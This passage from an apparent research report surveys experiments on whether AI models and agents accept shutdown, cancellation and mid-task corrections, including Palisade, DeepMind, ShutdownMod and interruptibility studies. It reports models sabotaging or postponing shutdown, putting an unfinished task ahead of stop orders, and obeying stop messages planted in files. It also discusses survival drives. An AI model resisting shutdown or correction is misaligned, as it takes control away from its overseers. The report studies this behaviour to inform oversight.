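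Palisade published a larger set of tests in 2026. According to Thorstad, it covered thirteen models, and the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Thorstad argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that the models had no evidence that shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt their assigned task.

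### What clearer instructions changed

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. By this strict measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance warning. Many of the other runs involved no sabotage. In these, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, much as an oracle might answer early to avoid a harder question later.

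When the researchers told Gemini that a shutdown notice might come and that it should comply, compliance rose to 84%. When they then told it that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

This is the first control in the table, and the result supports unclear instructions as the explanation. But the new wording both set the priority and explained how to comply, because Gemini sometimes stopped responding, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade's clarified wording was less effective even in DeepMind's version of the test, so the explanation of how to comply may have mattered. Testing the two additions separately would show how much each contributed. The DeepMind researchers don't claim that their instructions would work in other settings.

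Gemini's reasoning suggests that it was also unsure whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Its reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with one. A model that treats the notice as part of the challenge may interfere in an attempt to do what the user wants.

One reader of Palisade's results rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule. The model would earn points for completing the task unless it received a shutdown notice, after which it could earn points only by shutting down. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. This resembles giving a cancelled question its own score, although here the score existed only in the instructions. The result for o3 is the fairest test because the reader had refined the wording on the other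 two models.

### Protecting a task and wanting to survive

Both groups also looked for a drive to survive. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, every model it tested resisted more often. The DeepMind researchers told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, but this warning had no effect when the instructions gave priority to shutdown. In another condition, they sent the shutdown notice only after the model had submitted its answers, and Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run.

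That last condition is informative because a drive to keep running would give a model reason to resist even after its work was complete, while a drive only to protect its task would not. The result therefore counts against a strong drive to survive, but it is consistent with either defence of an unfinished task or confusion about which instruction to follow.

In the discussion that followed, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguished a narrow instrumental goal from a general one. A model with the narrow goal avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing the task it has just received. A model with the general goal would try to preserve itself whatever its task. He argued that the narrow goal and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results, though they didn't rule out a general goal.

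A critic replied that the theory never required a drive that carries over between tasks. Each time a model received a task, it could work out that being shut down would stop it from succeeding. If it then obeyed an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, this would show only that it put the instruction ahead of finishing the task. The critic also doubted that developers could write an instruction for every harmful method a capable model might find. The DeepMind researcher thought the difference between the two goals mattered for safety, because a model that takes its goals from its instructions will also take limits from them.

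For an oracle, the narrow goal is what matters, because an oracle could defend its question without wanting to stay switched on. Evidence against a survival drive is therefore little reassurance that it would accept a change to the question. As the DeepMind tests suggest, the harbour authority could tell its oracle at the outset that the authority may withdraw or change the question at any time, and that such a change takes priority over completing the forecast.

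### Tests on newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models by replaying recordings of AI agents at work. They cut each recording short, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and recorded its response. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and AI assistants. With six messages and ten cutting points for each, this came to 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the message came from an authorised operator.

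Agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. One of the six messages sent to the agents was close to a withdrawn question. It said that the team behind the request had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This message had the lowest failure rate in all three collections, at only 0.3% on SWE-chat. It was also the only one that didn't explicitly tell the agent to stop or say that someone had requested a halt.

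A system defending a fixed question would have as much reason to resist a cancellation as a shutdown, since either would prevent it from finishing. The low rate suggests that these models treat a task as something a person wants done, and stop when the person no longer wants it. But the pattern depended on the signature check, because in smaller tests without it, a message about an emergency halt by a human overseer had the lowest failure rate.

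Those smaller tests also show how much uncertainty about a message's source matters. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench. In the last column, the researchers planted the message in a file or query result that the agent read, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a planted message |
|---|---|---|---|
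| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 is the clearest case. It often ignored stop messages it couldn't verify and rarely obeyed fake ones, but it always stopped when it could check the signature. Much of its apparent resistance is probably caution about impostors, and an oracle would need some of that caution too.

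The signature check didn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these cases made up under 1% of all responses there. A separate AI model classified the reasons that agents gave. In 26% of the classified failures on SWE-chat, the agent put the task first, and in 8% it described the task as nearly finished. In another 19%, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing a shutdown, which looks more like a mistake about the procedure. Some agents also took a warning about their computing budget as a deadline. Kimi K3 hurried to apply its fix after one such warning.

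The cases in which the agent put the task first come closest to defending a goal, but an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The test also measures only what an agent does after the message arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant. The theory of oracles is mostly about this kind of resistance.

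Another benchmark, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), tests whether agents notice for themselves that they should stop. It gives them analytical tasks with several stages, and in some of them a condition for continuing has failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 23% of these cases. After the researchers told it that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit, it was right in 79%. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy in cases where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%.

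Unclear instructions explain a good part of Astra's behaviour, but not the results for most other agents. Given the same permission to stop, 12 of the 13 agents still chose correctly in fewer than half of the cases where they should have stopped. They may have been unable to recognise that the condition had failed, or recognised it and continued. Researchers could find out which by showing a fresh copy of each agent the same work and asking only whether the condition had failed.

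### Correcting a problem while a model is reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so a user may want to correct the problem statement before the answer arrives. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested such corrections on maths and programming problems. They altered each problem, let the model work on the altered version, and then inserted a correction that restored the original. Such a correction, which this report calls a clarification, might say that scores run from 1 to some maximum, not from 0.

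Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, three fairly small models whose reasoning the researchers could interrupt. When the correction came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors involved what the researchers call *self-doubt*, in which the model questioned whether the correction was right and continued with the original problem, even though the researchers had told it in its instructions that corrections might come.

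This could look like an oracle defending its first question. To test another explanation, Wu and colleagues added a short statement, written as if by the model, that it had verified that the correction came from the user. The loss of accuracy then disappeared on the two easier sets of maths problems. It shrank but remained on competition maths and programming, and Qwen3 still had particular trouble with programming.

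The results on the easier problems therefore suggest doubt about where the correction came from. This doubt had some basis, because the correction appeared within the model's own working, where users don't normally write. The remaining errors on harder problems suggest a limited ability to revise. Size also mattered, as the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 responded appropriately to corrections, but a 1.7-billion-parameter version did much worse, even on simple arithmetic.

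The added statement is an imperfect control, though. It puts a decision to accept the correction into the model's own reasoning, so it might also overcome a tendency to defend the original problem. A cleaner test would insert a verified correction that didn't affect the answer, such as a new name for a character. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the interruption itself would be the likely cause, since the model would have no reason to defend the original problem.

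Wu and colleagues also cut off the models' reasoning and required an immediate answer. The models often continued reasoning inside the answer, sometimes making it ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they wrote the extra reasoning as code comments. The models failed to stop, but they were not necessarily trying to protect the task. The smallest Qwen3 model sometimes wrote out its reasoning even after giving its answer, which the researchers attribute to training that had rewarded long reasoning.

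### Questions that users reveal over several turns

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. These details clarify the question without changing the user's aim.

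The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces than all at once. Their best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results on the same instruction more than doubled. Models often proposed a complete answer too early, guessing the missing details, and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the real ones.

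A model's reliance on its earlier answer resembles attachment to the first version of a question. Laban and colleagues included two conditions that help explain this reliance. In one, a model received all the pieces as a list in a single message. In the other, it received the same list after going through the whole conversation. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two OpenAI models on four of the tasks.

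| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then the full list | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second row shows that dividing the instruction did not make the task much harder. In both the second and fourth rows, the model had the full list when it gave its final answer, but GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower if it had already been through the conversation. Something in the conversation, probably including its own earlier answers, made the final answer worse.

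That still doesn't show that the model was defending anything, because old text can mislead a model just by being in its context. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's earlier answers with equally wrong answers labelled as someone else's work. If the model relied on those just as much, attachment to its first question would be a poor explanation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding between the user and the model. Training rewards models for giving helpful answers promptly, so it makes sense for a model to guess what a typical user would want. The simulated users then supplied the next detail without saying the guess was wrong, and the model could take this as agreement. Liu and colleagues argue that the problem isn't a lack of ability, because strong and weak models lost a similar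 share of their scores. In the original experiment, the models kept about 50% to 66% of what they scored with the full instruction.

They propose having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model sees it. They report that this recovers much of the lost performance, including for newer models such as GPT-5.2. The result fits their explanation, but the rewriting also removes the distracting earlier answers, so it doesn't show whether the model failed because the instructions were unclear or because it has a limited ability to revise. A better test would use a simulated user who explicitly rejects each wrong guess. If the model then recovered with its earlier answers still in view, the main problem would have been that the user hadn't told it those answers were wrong.

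Whichever explanation is right, the safest procedure for the harbour authority is to settle what it wants to know and then put the whole question to a fresh copy of the model.

### Users who revise a request midway

The models in these conversations could only write text. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, where earlier actions can have lasting effects, such as a half-completed form. They adapted 165 tasks so that the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail while the agent was working. The new message usually arrived after the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it took to complete the original request without interruption.

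When users corrected a mistake in their request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 of the 165 tasks, or 54%. The researchers judged success by the corrected request, so without the correction it completed only 4. With the correction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. These agents clearly acted on many of the corrections, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to defend the first request.

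The failures are harder to interpret. In one example, a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then adds that the journey starts at Randyland. An agent that fails may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the website's form and reports times for the wrong route. Zou and colleagues describe this as a failure to update the state of the website to match the new request. It looks like a limited ability to revise, since the agent accepts the correction in words and gains nothing obvious by keeping the old route.

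The comparison runs show what happens when an agent never receives the new message. To measure how hard it is to revise, researchers would also need runs in which the agent has the final request from the start. If Opus also completed 54% of the tasks in those runs, the interruption would not have hurt its performance, whereas a rate of 90% would mean the interruption had hurt it substantially.

Messages that dropped a detail made less difference, because agents that never received them often succeeded anyway. These messages removed only part of a request, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would respond if the user withdrew the whole request. When users sent several messages with necessary information, most models did better with each one. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved up to the second message, then fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with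 the third.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would have to give a model some influence over whether its question changes. Researchers could ask a model to forecast the harbour's traffic and send progress reports to a manager who is deciding whether to keep the question. In a comparison group, they would tell the model that the manager had already decided. If arguments for keeping the question appeared more often in the reports when the decision was still open, even at some loss of accuracy, unclear instructions or a limited ability to revise would not easily explain the difference.

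The choice of new question could show what the model was protecting, because fixed-question and current-question objectives favour opposite responses to the cargo question and to the monthly forecasts. Researchers could also vary the reason for the switch to cargo ships, telling some models that the authority had meant cargo all along and others that it had changed its mind. A model whose objective was to answer the question the authority originally meant should respond differently in the two cases.

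Researchers would still have to tell the model how they would score its forecast, because they can't determine its objective from its training. The experiment would therefore show only how the model pursues a goal given in its instructions. Biyani and colleagues note the same limit in their own tests, and warn that models might resist more strongly when pursuing goals they acquired in training.
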